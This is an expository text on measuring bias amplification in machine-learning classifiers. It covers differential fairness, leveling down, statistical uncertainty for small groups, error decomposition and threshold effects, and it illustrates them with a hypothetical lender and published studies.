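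The guarantee can fail even with only two groups, because the outcome that determines ε in the labels may not be the one that determines it in the predictions. Suppose group A's positive rate is 0.99 in the labels and 0.50 in the predictions, while group B's is 0.90 and 0.05. B is ten times as likely as A to have the negative outcome in the labels, and A is ten times as likely as B to have the positive outcome in the predictions. ε is therefore the same in both and the score is zero, even though the ratio of A's positive rate to B's has risen from 1.1 to 10.

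The subset theorem does not apply to the difference between the classifier's ε and the data's ε. A low ε across intersectional groups guarantees a low ε for sex, but amplification can be high for sex even when it is low across intersectional groups. In this example, the four groups are the same size.

| Group | Positive rate in labels | Positive rate in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Men of A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
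| Men of B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Women of A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Women of B | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The largest ratio between any two of the four groups is 2 in both the labels and the classifier's predictions, so the intersectional amplification score is zero. But men and women both have a rate of 0.45 in the labels, while the classifier gives men 0.60 and women 0.30, so the score for sex alone is 0.69. An evaluator therefore has to compute the score for each attribute as well as for the combination.

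A reversal is even harder to detect, because ε has no sign. If two groups swap rates of 0.50 and 0.25, the score is zero. If those rates instead become 0.30 and 0.40, the score is −0.405, which looks like an improvement even though the group that used to be ahead is now behind. And if the lender's classifier approved 10% of men of A and 55% of women of B instead of the other way around, the score without smoothing would still be 1.012. Keeping the sign solves this. The log ratio of men's approval rate to women's would go from +0.693 in the labels to −1.705 in the predictions, showing that the bias had reversed rather than grown.

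### Leveling down

A classifier's ε can fall without anyone being better off. The lender could bring its amplification to zero by cutting the approval rates of the other three groups to 0.20, exactly twice the rate for women of B. That would take loans away from 211 people and give no additional loans to women of B. Approving four more women of B instead would give a slightly lower score, −0.087, though at least one of those approvals would go to someone whose label is 0. The lowest possible score without smoothing is −0.693, and the lender could reach it by refusing all 920 people.

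Reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off is called leveling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness methods level down because it is mathematically convenient, and that no overarching legal, social or ethical reason requires it. The paper concedes that real improvement is harder, can take time and new data, and may not be possible for a well-designed system.

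The Adult experiments show signs of leveling down. Foulds and colleagues don't list approval rates by group, but they report accuracy and F1, which together determine the share of all people whom the network correctly marks as high earners:

$$\text{true positives} = \frac{F_1\,(1 - \text{accuracy})}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

Training toward parity reduced this share from 12.2% to 8.4%, and in Islam and colleagues' version from 12.7% to 6.3%. Some small groups may have gained, but overall the network correctly identified far fewer of the people with high incomes. If a landlord used such predictions to approve tenants, many qualified people would be turned down, even though accuracy would have dropped by less than four points.

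*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two classifiers. The first has a true positive rate of 50% in its worst-off group and 60% in its best-off group, while the second has rates of 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but the first counts as fairer because its differential fairness, computed from these rates, is 0.18, compared with 0.38 for the second.

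Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, is a weighted average of how far the worst-off group falls short of a perfect rate and how far it trails the best-off group in relative terms. The weight on the first part is α, which runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the smoothing constant. They recommend 0.75 where mistakes harm some groups more than others, 0.25 where similar treatment matters most, and 0.5 by default.

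The measure doesn't resolve their example. By their calculation, it, like differential fairness, rates the 50% and 60% classifier as fairer for every α below 0.81, which includes all three recommended settings.

The published formula also appears to contain a mistake. Its relative part divides the best-off group's shortfall by the worst-off group's, which gives 1, the worst possible value, when the groups are equal. Subtracting the ratio from 1 would correct this and reproduces the 0.81. The experimental results, however, match the uncorrected version. For example, an ordinary classifier that detected smiles in photographs had false positive rates from 0.08 to 0.36 across groups. With α = 0.5, the formula as printed gives 0.29 and the corrected one gives 0.57, while the paper reports 0.31. Inequality therefore improves those scores to some extent, and the rates in the same tables are better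 evidence.

The rates do show leveling down. On the smile data, a method called FairGrad, which reweights groups during training, raised the lowest false positive rate from 0.08 to 0.14 and the highest from 0.36 to 0.39. Differential fairness fell from 0.36 to 0.34. That fall is within the margin of error, but someone who saw only those two values would have no idea that both the best-off and the worst-off group had done worse. (The paper counts any deterioration in either group as leveling down, however small, so some methods will earn the description by chance.)

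*Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) later compared Foulds and colleagues' penalty with ordinary training on two text datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Lowest false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Differential fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
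| Anxiety | Penalty on ε | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hate speech | Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Hate speech | Penalty on ε | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

On the anxiety data, the penalty made both the best-off and worst-off groups worse off. On the hate speech data, both groups improved, but the best-off group improved more, so differential fairness got worse. The margins of error are wide (from 0.05 to 0.17 for the values in the last column), so these results are better read as examples of what can happen than as measurements of the penalty's effect.

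The same paper tries to improve results for the worst-off groups directly, by creating extra training examples for small groups from examples of the broader groups they belong to. On hate speech, this lowered the range of false positive rates to between 0.06 and 0.36 with no loss of accuracy. On the anxiety data, it lowered the range to between 0.13 and 0.35, but accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

### Ratios against differences

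Like ε, DF bias amplification also measures ratios. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that ratios are usually a better choice than differences. They asked five sets of authors who had used differences why, and all five said it was because earlier papers had.

For two groups with rates $M_0$ and $M_1$, they define a difference measure and a ratio measure, both zero at parity:

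$$\epsilon_d = |M_1 - M_0| \qquad\qquad \epsilon_r = 1 - \frac{\min(M_0, M_1)}{\max(M_0, M_1)} = \frac{\epsilon_d}{\max(M_0, M_1)}$$

No rate is above 1, so the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference measure. A limit on the ratio therefore limits the difference, but not the other way around. For example, false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, but one group is twice as likely to suffer the mistake. With a differential fairness of ε, two groups' rates can differ by at most $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$, which is 0.20 when ε is 0.223, the value that corresponds to the 80% rule.

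The choice between a difference and a ratio matters more when the rates are close to zero. Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million logistic regression models with random weights and evaluated them on COMPAS and a lie detection dataset. The groups' accuracies stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and in that range the difference and the ratio nearly determined each other. Error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and a small difference could occur with almost any ratio. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs kept many differences small without any fairness training, but the ratios still covered the whole range. A model can therefore meet a limit on the difference without being fair in any demanding sense.

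This argument applies to the size of a disparity at one moment, but not to amplification. The larger of the two rates can change between the labels and the predictions, so neither kind of amplification limits the other. The stricter classifier from the first comparison shrinks the gap between men and women but raises ε by 0.29. A more lenient classifier can do the opposite. If rates of 0.10 and 0.05 in the labels become 0.40 and 0.30 in the predictions, the gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 while ε falls from 0.69 to 0.29.

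Maheshwari and colleagues also prefer ratios, partly because rates of 0.01 and 0.02 show the same relative disadvantage as rates of 0.10 and 0.20. But with a thousand people in each group, the disadvantage affects ten people in the first case and a hundred in the second. An evaluator who wants to know how many people a classifier affects needs the difference. Yeh and colleagues recommend that studies using differences report ratios as well, and the same advice to report both suits a study that uses ε.

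### Reporting the rates beside the score

Most of these problems disappear if the evaluator publishes each group's size, its rate of positive labels and its rate of positive predictions. A reader can then see whether the worst pair changed, whether a disparity reversed, and whether one group gained approvals or another lost them.

With only a few groups, it is also easy to list the change for every pair. For the lender's unsmoothed approval rates, a positive log ratio means that the first group has the higher rate.

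| Pair | Log ratio in labels | Log ratio in predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of A and women of B | 0.693 | 1.705 | +1.012 |
| Women of A and women of B | 0.470 | 1.308 | +0.838 |
| Men of B and women of B | 0.336 | 1.099 | +0.762 |
| Men of A and men of B | 0.357 | 0.606 | +0.249 |
| Men of A and women of A | 0.223 | 0.396 | +0.173 |
| Women of A and men of B | 0.134 | 0.210 | +0.076 |

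No disparity reversed, and the same pair is furthest apart in both columns, so the single score accurately describes the worst case for this lender. All six disparities grew, and the three largest increases involve the twenty women of B. Without them, the score would be 0.249.

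## Telling amplification from chance

Most of the lender's amplification score comes from the twenty women of B, so chance could easily have changed it. Suppose the classifier approves each woman of B with a probability of 0.10. In a sample of twenty, it would approve exactly two only 29% of the time. The table shows what the lender would have reported from other samples, with α = 0.5 and everything else unchanged.

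| Women of B approved | Chance | ε_model | DF bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 3.14 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.04 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.94 | 0.30 |

One fewer approval raises ε_model from 1.53 to 2.04, whereas one fewer among the 400 men of A would change it by less than 0.005.

### Why the largest ratio tends to come out too high

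An average over groups lets some of this noise cancel, but ε keeps only the largest log ratio. For any noisy quantities $X_1, \dots, X_k$,

$$E\left[\max_i X_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i E[X_i]$$

because the maximum is at least as large as each $X_i$ in every sample. The two sides differ whenever chance can change which quantity comes out on top.

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with the same probability of 0.40, and its three large groups happen to come out at exactly 40%. The twenty women of B will usually land a little above or below that, and either result counts as a disparity. With α = 0.5, ε averages 0.22 over the possible results. That is about the value that corresponds to the 80% rule, for a lender that treats everyone alike. (Smoothing pulls the other way when a small group's true rate is far from one half, so the estimate isn't too high in every case.)

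Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how far a classifier's results vary across groups, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. They proved that three of the measures are too high on average, and in simulations they found that all six are. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into more and more groups, the overestimate grew. A classifier's results can therefore appear to vary more across language groups than across age groups because there are more language groups.

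This is also a reason not to subtract the ε of a large training set from the ε of a small test set. Suppose the even-handed lender's training files contain 200 women of B, and everyone in the files has a 40% chance of a positive label. Under the same simplification, ε_data averages about 0.07. Subtracting it from 0.22 gives an amplification of 0.15, although neither the labels nor the classifier favors anyone.

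Computing both values on the same people removes much of this error, but not all of it. The upward error is largest when the groups' true rates are nearly equal. If a classifier has brought the groups to parity, its ε will therefore be overstated by more than the labels' ε, and the score will understate the improvement.

### Enough data in every group

Foulds and colleagues prove that a group's observed positive rate will be close to its true rate if the group is large enough. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error is at most of the order

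$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is and $m$ is the number of examples from that group. The size of the whole dataset doesn't appear. When Foulds and colleagues divided the Adult data by race, gender and nationality, the median group had 172 people and the smallest had 5. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.08 for the median group and 0.45 for the smallest, so the guarantee says almost nothing about a group of five.

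The bound also limits the error in a rate, but ε depends on the rate's logarithm. Lowering a rate of 0.55 by 0.05 changes its log by 0.10, while lowering a rate of 0.10 by the same amount changes its log by 0.69. The groups that most affect ε often have both few members and a low rate.

### Labels and predictions for the same people

Amplification has one statistical advantage over an ordinary disparity, which is that the labels and predictions describe the same people. If an unusually creditworthy set of women happens to enter the sample, their positive rate rises in both, and the difference hardly moves. For the simple comparison by sex, the standard error of the amplification is

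$$\sqrt{\frac{e_{\text{men}} - d_{\text{men}}^2}{n_{\text{men}}} + \frac{e_{\text{women}} - d_{\text{women}}^2}{n_{\text{women}}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $e$ is the share whose prediction differs from their label, and $d$ is the positive rate in the predictions minus the positive rate in the labels.

If the lender's classifier is correct for 80% of men and 80% of women, the amplification of 0.054 has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.115, so the near-doubling of the sex gap could be due to chance. Treating the labels and predictions as independent samples would give a much wider interval, from −0.040 to 0.148. If the classifier were correct 95% of the time, the interval would run from 0.024 to 0.084, because its predictions would rarely differ from the labels and the amplification would vary less by chance.

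Suppose that both approved women of B are among the five with positive labels. The classifier then disagrees with the labels about three women, and refuses all three. If its errors were equally likely to go either way, three errors would all go the same way one time in four. Six errors that all went the same way would be fairly convincing, since that happens by chance only 3% of the time. At this error rate, the lender would need about 40 women of B to see six errors.

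An evaluator can make such calculations before collecting data. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, treat the number of people needed to detect a gap as a measure of bias in itself, with a larger number meaning less bias. They use a standard formula, which for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection becomes

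$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2.80}{\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}}\right)^2$$

For rates of 0.25 and 0.10, the formula gives a sample size of about 96 people in each of two separate groups. It takes the two rates as given, so it is better suited to planning an audit than to judging a result.

### Estimating amplification with a Bayesian model

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* describes a way to get better estimates for small groups. The evaluator runs the classifier on a development set and fits two models that use only the protected attributes, one to predict the labels and the other to predict the classifier's outputs. Each model gives a posterior distribution over every group's positive rate. The evaluator draws a set of rates from each posterior, computes ε_data and ε_model, subtracts the first from the second, and repeats this many times. The differences show which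 values of amplification are plausible.

Smoothed EDF corresponds to the simplest such model, in which each group's rate depends only on its own members. Foulds and colleagues recommend a hierarchical logistic regression instead. For the lender, it would be

$$\ell_s \sim \text{Normal}\left(c + \beta_{\text{sex}} + \beta_{\text{ethnic group}},\; \sigma\right), \qquad P(y = 1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell_s}}$$

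where $\ell_s$ is the log odds of a positive outcome in group $s$. The expression with $c$ and the two β terms is an ordinary logistic regression, which adds an effect of being a woman to an effect of belonging to B. The standard deviation σ allows each group to depart from that sum, and the model learns σ along with everything else. A large group with an unusual rate keeps its rate, while a small one moves toward what its sex and ethnic group would suggest.

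If the effects of sex and ethnic group add up in log odds, the rates in the lender's three larger groups imply a positive rate for women of B of 0.26 in the labels and 0.17 in the predictions. That gives an amplification of 0.53 without using the twenty women's outcomes. The hierarchical model would combine these estimates with the women's observed rates of 0.25 and 0.10. The evidence for amplification is therefore somewhat stronger than three decisions alone would provide, as long as the additive pattern is roughly right.

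That assumption fits poorly with the purpose of an intersectional measure, which is to detect combined harms that exceed the sum of their parts. The model will underestimate such an extra harm to a small group until there is enough data to outweigh the assumption. Four groups also provide very little information about σ, so how far the estimate for women of B can depart from the additive prediction depends largely on the evaluator's prior for σ.

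Foulds and colleagues compared the estimators on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. To test each estimator on scarce data, they used it to estimate ε from 1% of each dataset and measured how far the result was from a consensus value, the median of all the models' estimates on the full data.

| Estimator | Average error in ε, Adult | Average error in ε, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| EDF | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Dirichlet model (as in smoothed EDF) | 0.740 | 0.485 |
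| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

The hierarchical model did best on Adult, and plain Bayesian logistic regression did best on COMPAS. In a separate test of how well each model predicted held-out outcomes by group, the hierarchical model was never the best, but it was the only one that beat both EDF and the Dirichlet model in every comparison. The gains were small when data were plentiful.

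They also made synthetic versions of both datasets, keeping the original group sizes but generating outcomes from a known formula, so they knew the true ε. The hierarchical model and a weighted average of all the models came closest to it overall. The Dirichlet model gave accurate single estimates, but on the synthetic Adult data its posterior distribution missed the true value.

They found that averaging each group's rate over the posterior and then computing ε once gave good estimates. Computing ε for every draw and taking the median often gave a different answer, sometimes far from the truth. This is probably because each draw adds noise to the rates, and ε depends on the largest ratio between them, which noise tends to push up. It is safer to compute the reported ε from the averaged rates and use the draws only for its uncertainty.

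With little data, the models' estimates differed on whether the classifiers increased or reduced bias, but with the full data they all showed an increase on both datasets. For COMPAS, the hierarchical model estimated amplification at around 0.5, with quartiles of about 0.35 and 0.65. Those quartiles enclose only half of the posterior. If the posterior is roughly bell-shaped, a 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.94, so an increase is likely but its size is very uncertain. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, but they averaged differences between two racial groups, while the 0.5 estimate uses the largest ratio across groups defined by race and gender.

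The method fits its two models separately, so it ignores that the labels and predictions belong to the same people. When a classifier mostly agrees with the labels, this makes the interval for the difference too wide. An evaluator can avoid this by modelling the four combinations of label and prediction within each group and calculating both positive rates from each draw.

### When a bootstrap works

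A bootstrap estimates a score's uncertainty from many resamples, each made by drawing people from the dataset at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. The evaluator recomputes the score on each resample, and the middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval. For amplification scores, each person's label and prediction must be drawn together.

The bootstrap works well for large groups. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared intervals for the gap between a group's positive rate and everyone else's on the Adult dataset. For 1,522 Black people, the bootstrap gave −0.130 to −0.098 and a Bayesian calculation gave −0.127 to −0.097. For a group of two girls under 18, the bootstrap gave −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for two people, while the Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488.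 The bootstrap can only reuse the outcomes it has, so if a classifier has refused everyone in a group, every resample will show the whole group refused.

A different failure occurs when there are many groups of modest size. The observed rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more, so a measure of spread is even higher in the resamples than in the data. Lum and colleagues showed this with the variance of the groups' rates. Its upward error is the average sampling variance of the rates, so one can correct it by subtracting that amount, or nearly twice that amount in a bootstrap. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

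| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected for both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On Adult, the uncorrected intervals showed a clear difference in true positive rates across racial and age groups, but the intervals corrected for both layers included zero. The correction applies to the variance, which measures spread across all groups. Lum and colleagues have no comparable formula for a maximum such as ε.

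A bootstrap interval for ε will nearly always lie above zero, even for a perfectly fair classifier, because ε is never negative and almost any resample will show some disparity. An interval above zero is therefore not evidence of unfairness. The difference ε_model − ε_data, however, can be positive or negative, so an interval for it can include zero.

### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara and colleagues replace a fixed limit on disparity with a statistical test. They compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the rate for everyone outside the group. If there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions both inside and outside the group, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian model with a flat Dirichlet prior, draw samples from its posterior, and report a disparity if the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates excludes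 zero.

The test also shows when a group is too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a classifier gives negative predictions to half of the population, at least nine members of a group of ten must receive them for the group to qualify as disadvantaged. If the classifier gives them to 90% of the population, even a group with only negative predictions would need at least 35 members to qualify.

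Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a rule that flags any gap above 0.1, using 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. The rule flagged small groups whose intervals included zero. For one COMPAS group, the rule's result changed in about half of the splits, while the test's result stayed the same in all of them. On Adult, the rule also missed smaller gaps in large groups that the test detected.

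They don't test amplification, and running their test once on the labels and once on the predictions doesn't test it either. For women of B against all other applicants, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.32 to 0.04 in the labels and from about −0.41 to −0.13 in the predictions. The gap would be significant in the predictions but not in the labels. That doesn't show that the two gaps differ significantly, and the intervals overlap a great deal.

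Their mathematics can be extended to test for amplification. The large-sample result holds for any smooth function of the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, and the Bayesian version works in the same way. An evaluator can divide people into eight cells by whether they belong to the group, their label and their prediction. Amplification of the gap is a smooth function of the eight cell probabilities, and the cells keep each person's label paired with their prediction. If the two approved women of B have positive labels, a flat prior gives an interval of about −0.3 to just above zero for the change in their gap. The interval includes zero, so the test would not confirm amplification. ε is not smooth where two pairs of groups tie for the largest ratio, so the large-sample version suits one chosen pair of groups better than the maximum over all pairs.

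*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns these yes-or-no verdicts into a score. For a group whose gap has an interval from $\ell$ to $u$, the significant excess is the distance from zero to the interval:

$$\text{excess} = \begin{cases} \max(0, \ell) & \text{if the observed gap is positive or zero} \\ \max(0, -u) & \text{if it is negative} \end{cases}$$

The overall score is the average over all groups. For women of B, the observed gap is 0.18 in the labels, with an excess of zero, and 0.33 in the predictions, with an excess of about 0.13. Subtracting one excess from the other would repeat the mistake of comparing two separate tests. It is better to compute an interval for the amplification itself and take the excess from that, which the definition allows.

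The paper also uses the idea in training. Its method, SAFER, mainly penalizes disparities too large to be noise. The experiments measured fairness by gaps in true positive rates. Among settings that at least halved the excess score on Adult, SAFER's best prediction error was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for a penalty that ignores uncertainty. This comparison favors SAFER, because its training objective approximates the score used to select the settings. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants where almost no gap was statistically detectable, SAFER's error stayed at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty, while a version without the significance threshold raised the error to about 0.69.

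A zero excess means only that the data do not establish a disparity, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges. If a disparity does exist, SAFER then does little to reduce it. The score also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the excess for women of B would rise from 0.13 to almost 0.29. A lender could lower its score by testing fewer people, so the sample sizes have to be reported with it.

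### Variation between training runs

All of these methods take the classifier as fixed. But training usually involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, and a second run on the same data can produce an equally accurate classifier with different bias. Wang and Russakovsky explain that training rewards accuracy but doesn't constrain how equally accurate classifiers differ in other respects.

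In one experiment, researchers trained three image network designs, five times each, to recognize whether people in celebrity photographs were young or had a big nose. A measure of accuracy ranked the designs consistently. But their 95% confidence intervals overlapped for both amplification and the gap in false positive rates, so the experiment could not show which design was fairer. Changing the proportion of images that fit the stereotype, such as young women and older men, produced clear differences in amplification.

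Many researchers do not report this variation. Wang and Russakovsky examined 48 papers from three leading conferences and found that 25 reported at least one fairness result without error bars. They counted papers that gave an average over several runs but not the spread.

A bootstrap on one trained model doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model six times, changing only the random seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, results varied 2.7 times as widely across runs as the bootstrap interval from a single run would suggest. The study tested speech recognition, but a classifier's results also vary with both the random seed and the test sample.

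Which source of variation matters depends on the claim. A lender that wants to know whether the classifier it already uses amplifies bias needs to account only for chance in which applicants were sampled. A researcher who claims that one training method amplifies bias less than another also needs repeated training runs. More runs do not make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same twenty women.

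### Reporting the uncertainty

The lender could report its result as follows.

1. Choose the groups, the measure and α before looking at the predictions, and use the same held-out people for the labels and the predictions.
2. Publish a count for each combination of label and prediction in every group. Anyone can then redo the analysis with the pairing intact.
3. Give a 95% interval for ε_model − ε_data next to the estimate. Resample people within each group if every outcome is common there, and use a Bayesian model if any count is below about 30.
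4. Give an interval for the signed change between each pair of groups, and state how many pairs there were. At the 5% level, about one unchanged pair in twenty will look significant by chance.
5. Recompute the score without the smallest group, as a check on how much depends on it. Keep that group in the main result.
6. For a claim about a training method, train at least five times with different seeds and show every result.
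7. If an interval includes zero, write that the data do not settle whether the classifier amplifies bias, and state how many more people from the group it would take to find out.

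## Finding where the amplification comes from

An amplification score shows how far a classifier has widened a gap. A lender who wants to narrow it again also needs to know which decisions widened it. For the simple gap, the answer begins with an identity mentioned earlier. In any group of $n$ people,

$$\hat p - p = \frac{\text{FP} - \text{FN}}{n}$$

where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Correct decisions drop out because they count equally in both rates.

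If the classifier makes one false positive and four false negatives among the twenty women of B, the shift is (1 − 4)/20, or −0.15, which is the fall from 0.25 to 0.10. Those two rates alone don't determine the errors, since no false positives and three false negatives would give the same shift, as would two false positives and five false negatives. In that last case, both approvals went to poor candidates and the lender refused all five good ones.

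Amplification between two groups is one group's shift minus the other's, and it splits into a part from each kind of error:

$$\text{amplification} = \left(\frac{\text{FP}_1}{n_1} - \frac{\text{FP}_2}{n_2}\right) + \left(\frac{\text{FN}_2}{n_2} - \frac{\text{FN}_1}{n_1}\right)$$

If men of A have 50 false positives and 30 false negatives, false positives add 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075 to the gap and false negatives add 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125, for the total of 0.20 found earlier. Most of the widening then comes from rejecting good candidates who are women of B, and the rest from approving poor candidates who are men of A.

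Errors widen the gap between two groups only if they change the groups' approval rates in different directions or by different amounts. The rate falls by 0.03 for women of A and by 0.15 for women of B, so the gap between them grows by 0.12. If every group's rate fell by 0.05, no gap would change. Errors that cancel out within a group don't affect the gaps either.

The same counts explain DF bias amplification if one divides by the number of positive labels $P$ instead of the size of the group:

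$$\frac{\hat p}{p} = 1 + \frac{\text{FP} - \text{FN}}{P}$$

This factor is 1.1 for men of A and 0.4 for women of B, so the largest ratio grew by a factor of 1.1/0.4 = 2.75. On the log scale, the drop for women of B accounts for 0.92 of the 1.01 increase, so about nine tenths of the lender's score comes from a net loss of three approvals among these women.

### A test on school science answers

Wang and colleagues used this decomposition in a 2026 study of automated scoring that compared English learners with other students. Their data come from the grade 8 California Science Test, in which human raters score short written answers 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and typically fewer than 4% of their answers to a question got the top score.

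The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, so that the test sets would contain enough high-scoring learners. The scorer was BERT, a language model already trained on general text. They trained it on only 1% of the training answers, to imitate a smaller exam, and did this ten times per question with different random seeds. On all five questions, BERT widened the gap in top scores by 0.007 to 0.016, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores. The increases were statistically significant, but the tests covered only variation between training runs.

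Their explanation is that training minimizes the average error over all answers, so each group influences the model in proportion to its size. High-scoring learners wrote less than 1% of the answers. The model therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students, and may score those students' way of writing as if it were knowledge of science.

Wang and colleagues expect this to produce more false positives among other students and more false negatives among learners. The higher rate of false negatives among learners doesn't necessarily follow, because the identity counts errors as a share of the whole group. Suppose 4% of learners and 24% of other students deserve the top score. If a scorer misses 10% of the other students' good answers, their false negative share is 2.4%. The scorer would have to miss 60% of the learners' good answers to reach the same share.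 Much of the amplification could therefore come from overrating other students.

Their remedy, BRIDGE, creates new training examples. GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a high-scoring answer by another student and rewrites it in the style of a real answer by a learner. A second model, trained to tell real answers from synthetic ones, filters out unconvincing rewrites. The table compares 20 such examples per question with 20 real high-scoring answers by learners, 20 copies of answers already in the training set, and 20 paraphrases of those answers.

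| Question | No additions | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | −0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0088 | 0.0121 | 0.0132 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 | 0.0075 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0200 | 0.0223 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0131 | 0.0119 | 0.0142 | 0.0050 |

BRIDGE lowered amplification on four questions, and accuracy changed by no more than about a quarter of a point. On question 4, nothing lowered it, not even real answers. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 0.013.

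On question 5, BRIDGE did much better than real answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples separate content from style more cleanly. The examples may instead have made the scorer too generous to weak answers in a learner's style, which would also lower the measured amplification. The false positives and false negatives in each group would show which explanation is right, but the results table gives only the total amplification.

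### The decision threshold

A classifier's errors sometimes favor one group because nobody chose its decision threshold carefully. In the COCO image data, 71.2% of the images that Zhao and colleagues tested showed men, but their model predicted a man in 75.6%. Wang and Russakovsky took the published predictions and adjusted the threshold for "man" until the predicted share on validation images matched the true one. This lowered the 2017 score on the test images from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' constraint method, which was designed to reduce amplification, had only lowered it to 0.021.

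A score computed at the default threshold of 0.5 therefore depends on both what the model has learned and where the cutoff is set. Two models can differ in amplification at 0.5 just because one gives higher probabilities overall. To avoid this, Wang and Russakovsky take the share of positive labels in the training data, say 43%, and set the threshold so that the highest-scoring 43% of validation cases count as positive. They also mention averaging amplification over all thresholds, which suits comparisons between models better than audits of decisions. If a system already in use has a threshold of 0.5, people experience its amplification at that threshold, so an evaluator should report that figure alongside the one at the matched threshold.

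The drop to 0.001 is in an average over 66 objects, and opposite changes cancel in that score, so the drop doesn't show that the model was otherwise unbiased. Matching the total also doesn't always help. The lender's classifier already approves almost as many people as have positive labels (393 against 395), so a mismatch in totals can't explain its amplification.

The problem persists in newer models. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text, as a gender classifier without training it for the task. On whole faces, the scores for men and women fell on opposite sides of the default threshold of zero. On images of only the eye region, women's scores shifted upward, so the classifier labelled many women as men. Low resolution could not explain this, so the researchers replaced the default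 with a threshold fitted on training data. Whole-face accuracy hardly changed, because those scores were already centered on zero.

### Experiments with planted bias

In real data, it is hard to tell why a classifier's errors skew in the direction of the bias, because many factors vary at once. Hall and colleagues therefore introduced a bias of known size. They took standard collections of small images, randomly labeled half of the object classes positive and the rest negative, and created two groups by inverting some of the images. They inverted positive images with probability $0.5 - b$ and negative ones with probability $0.5 + b$. With $b = 0.3$, 80% of the ordinary images are positive but only 20% of the inverted ones are. Inversion doesn't change which object an image shows, and a network can detect it almost perfectly.

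They then trained image networks, usually 20 per setting, and measured the attribute-to-task score on test images. The networks amplified the bias at intermediate values of $b$, and generally more as $b$ grew, until the data were so biased that little room was left for amplification. The researchers measured no amplification at $b = 0$, but the directional score can miss it in balanced data.

Amplification was high for small networks, lowest for medium ones and higher again for large ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can learn both the object and the group and uses the group to become more confident. Deeper and wider networks were always more accurate, so accuracy was a poor guide to amplification. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, gave the best accuracy at a setting of 0.00019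 and the least amplification at 0.00052, so a developer may have to accept slightly lower accuracy or slightly more amplification.

Overconfidence, meaning that a network is right less often than its confidence scores imply, was only weakly related to amplification. As overconfidence rose, amplification increased among larger networks but decreased among small ones.

Amplification also varied with the amount of training data. It was low with very few images, rose as the training set grew, and then fell again. It was probably low at first because a network with very little data memorizes accidental patterns and doesn't learn the planted bias well enough to exaggerate it. A developer who collects more data could therefore see amplification rise before it falls.

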